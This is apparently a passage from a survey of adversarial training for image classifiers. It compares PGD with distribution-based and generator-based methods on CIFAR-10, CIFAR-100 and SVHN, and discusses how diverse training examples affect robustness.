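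| Source of training examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.3% | 24.5% | 73.4% |
| Distribution optimised for each image | 50.6% | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Generator that outputs means and spreads | 50.0% | 26.9% | 75.0% |
| Generator with random input | 49.8% | 26.8% | 74.1% |

The gains over PGD were modest but consistent, and accuracy on clean images was about the same or slightly better. The generator with the random input can represent more kinds of distribution than the others, but this didn't make the classifier more robust. The per-image distributions did best, but training with them takes about five times as long as with PGD. In another comparison, where Dong and colleagues used a larger classifier and a better training set-up for both methods, the lead of the per-image distributions under a 100-step PGD attack shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8.

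Dong and colleagues also varied the entropy weight, starting from zero. Raising it generally increased entropy and made the classifier more robust, but too much weight made it less robust. This is useful evidence that diversity helps, because the rest of the method stayed the same. However, they don't report how strong the attacks were at each weight, so the effects of diversity and strength can't be fully separated. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) also train on examples from a distribution that favours high loss, and report results that match or beat several other methods.

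Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that ADA generated with and without its diversity term. With the term, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.9% on clean images and from an average of 85.0% to 88.3% under four attacks. Only the loss changed, so the comparison is relatively clean, but the term also improves ADA's transfer, so it probably made the examples stronger as well as more diverse. The test was also easy, because the attacks targeted an undefended classifier and were never adapted to the ones trained on ADA's examples.

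Kim and colleagues use these results as evidence that ADA's examples are diverse. *FSPGD* (2025), which presents an attack on networks that label every pixel, similarly calls its examples "sufficiently diverse" because they get past defended models. A strong attack could get past those models with one pattern, so success against a defence can't replace a direct measurement of diversity.

Diversity can also mean training on several attacks at once. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that detectors of fake images generally became more robust when their training examples came from several attacks and surrogate models. In tests that left one attack out of training, robustness depended heavily on how well the training attacks matched the test attacks. Variety may therefore help partly because it makes the training more likely to include the attack that the detector will face.

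*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* trains a generator directly for robustness. The generator produces noise that is added to training images to help lower the classifier's error on several types of adversarial perturbation. The paper reports much better robustness across these types than earlier methods, with little extra computation.
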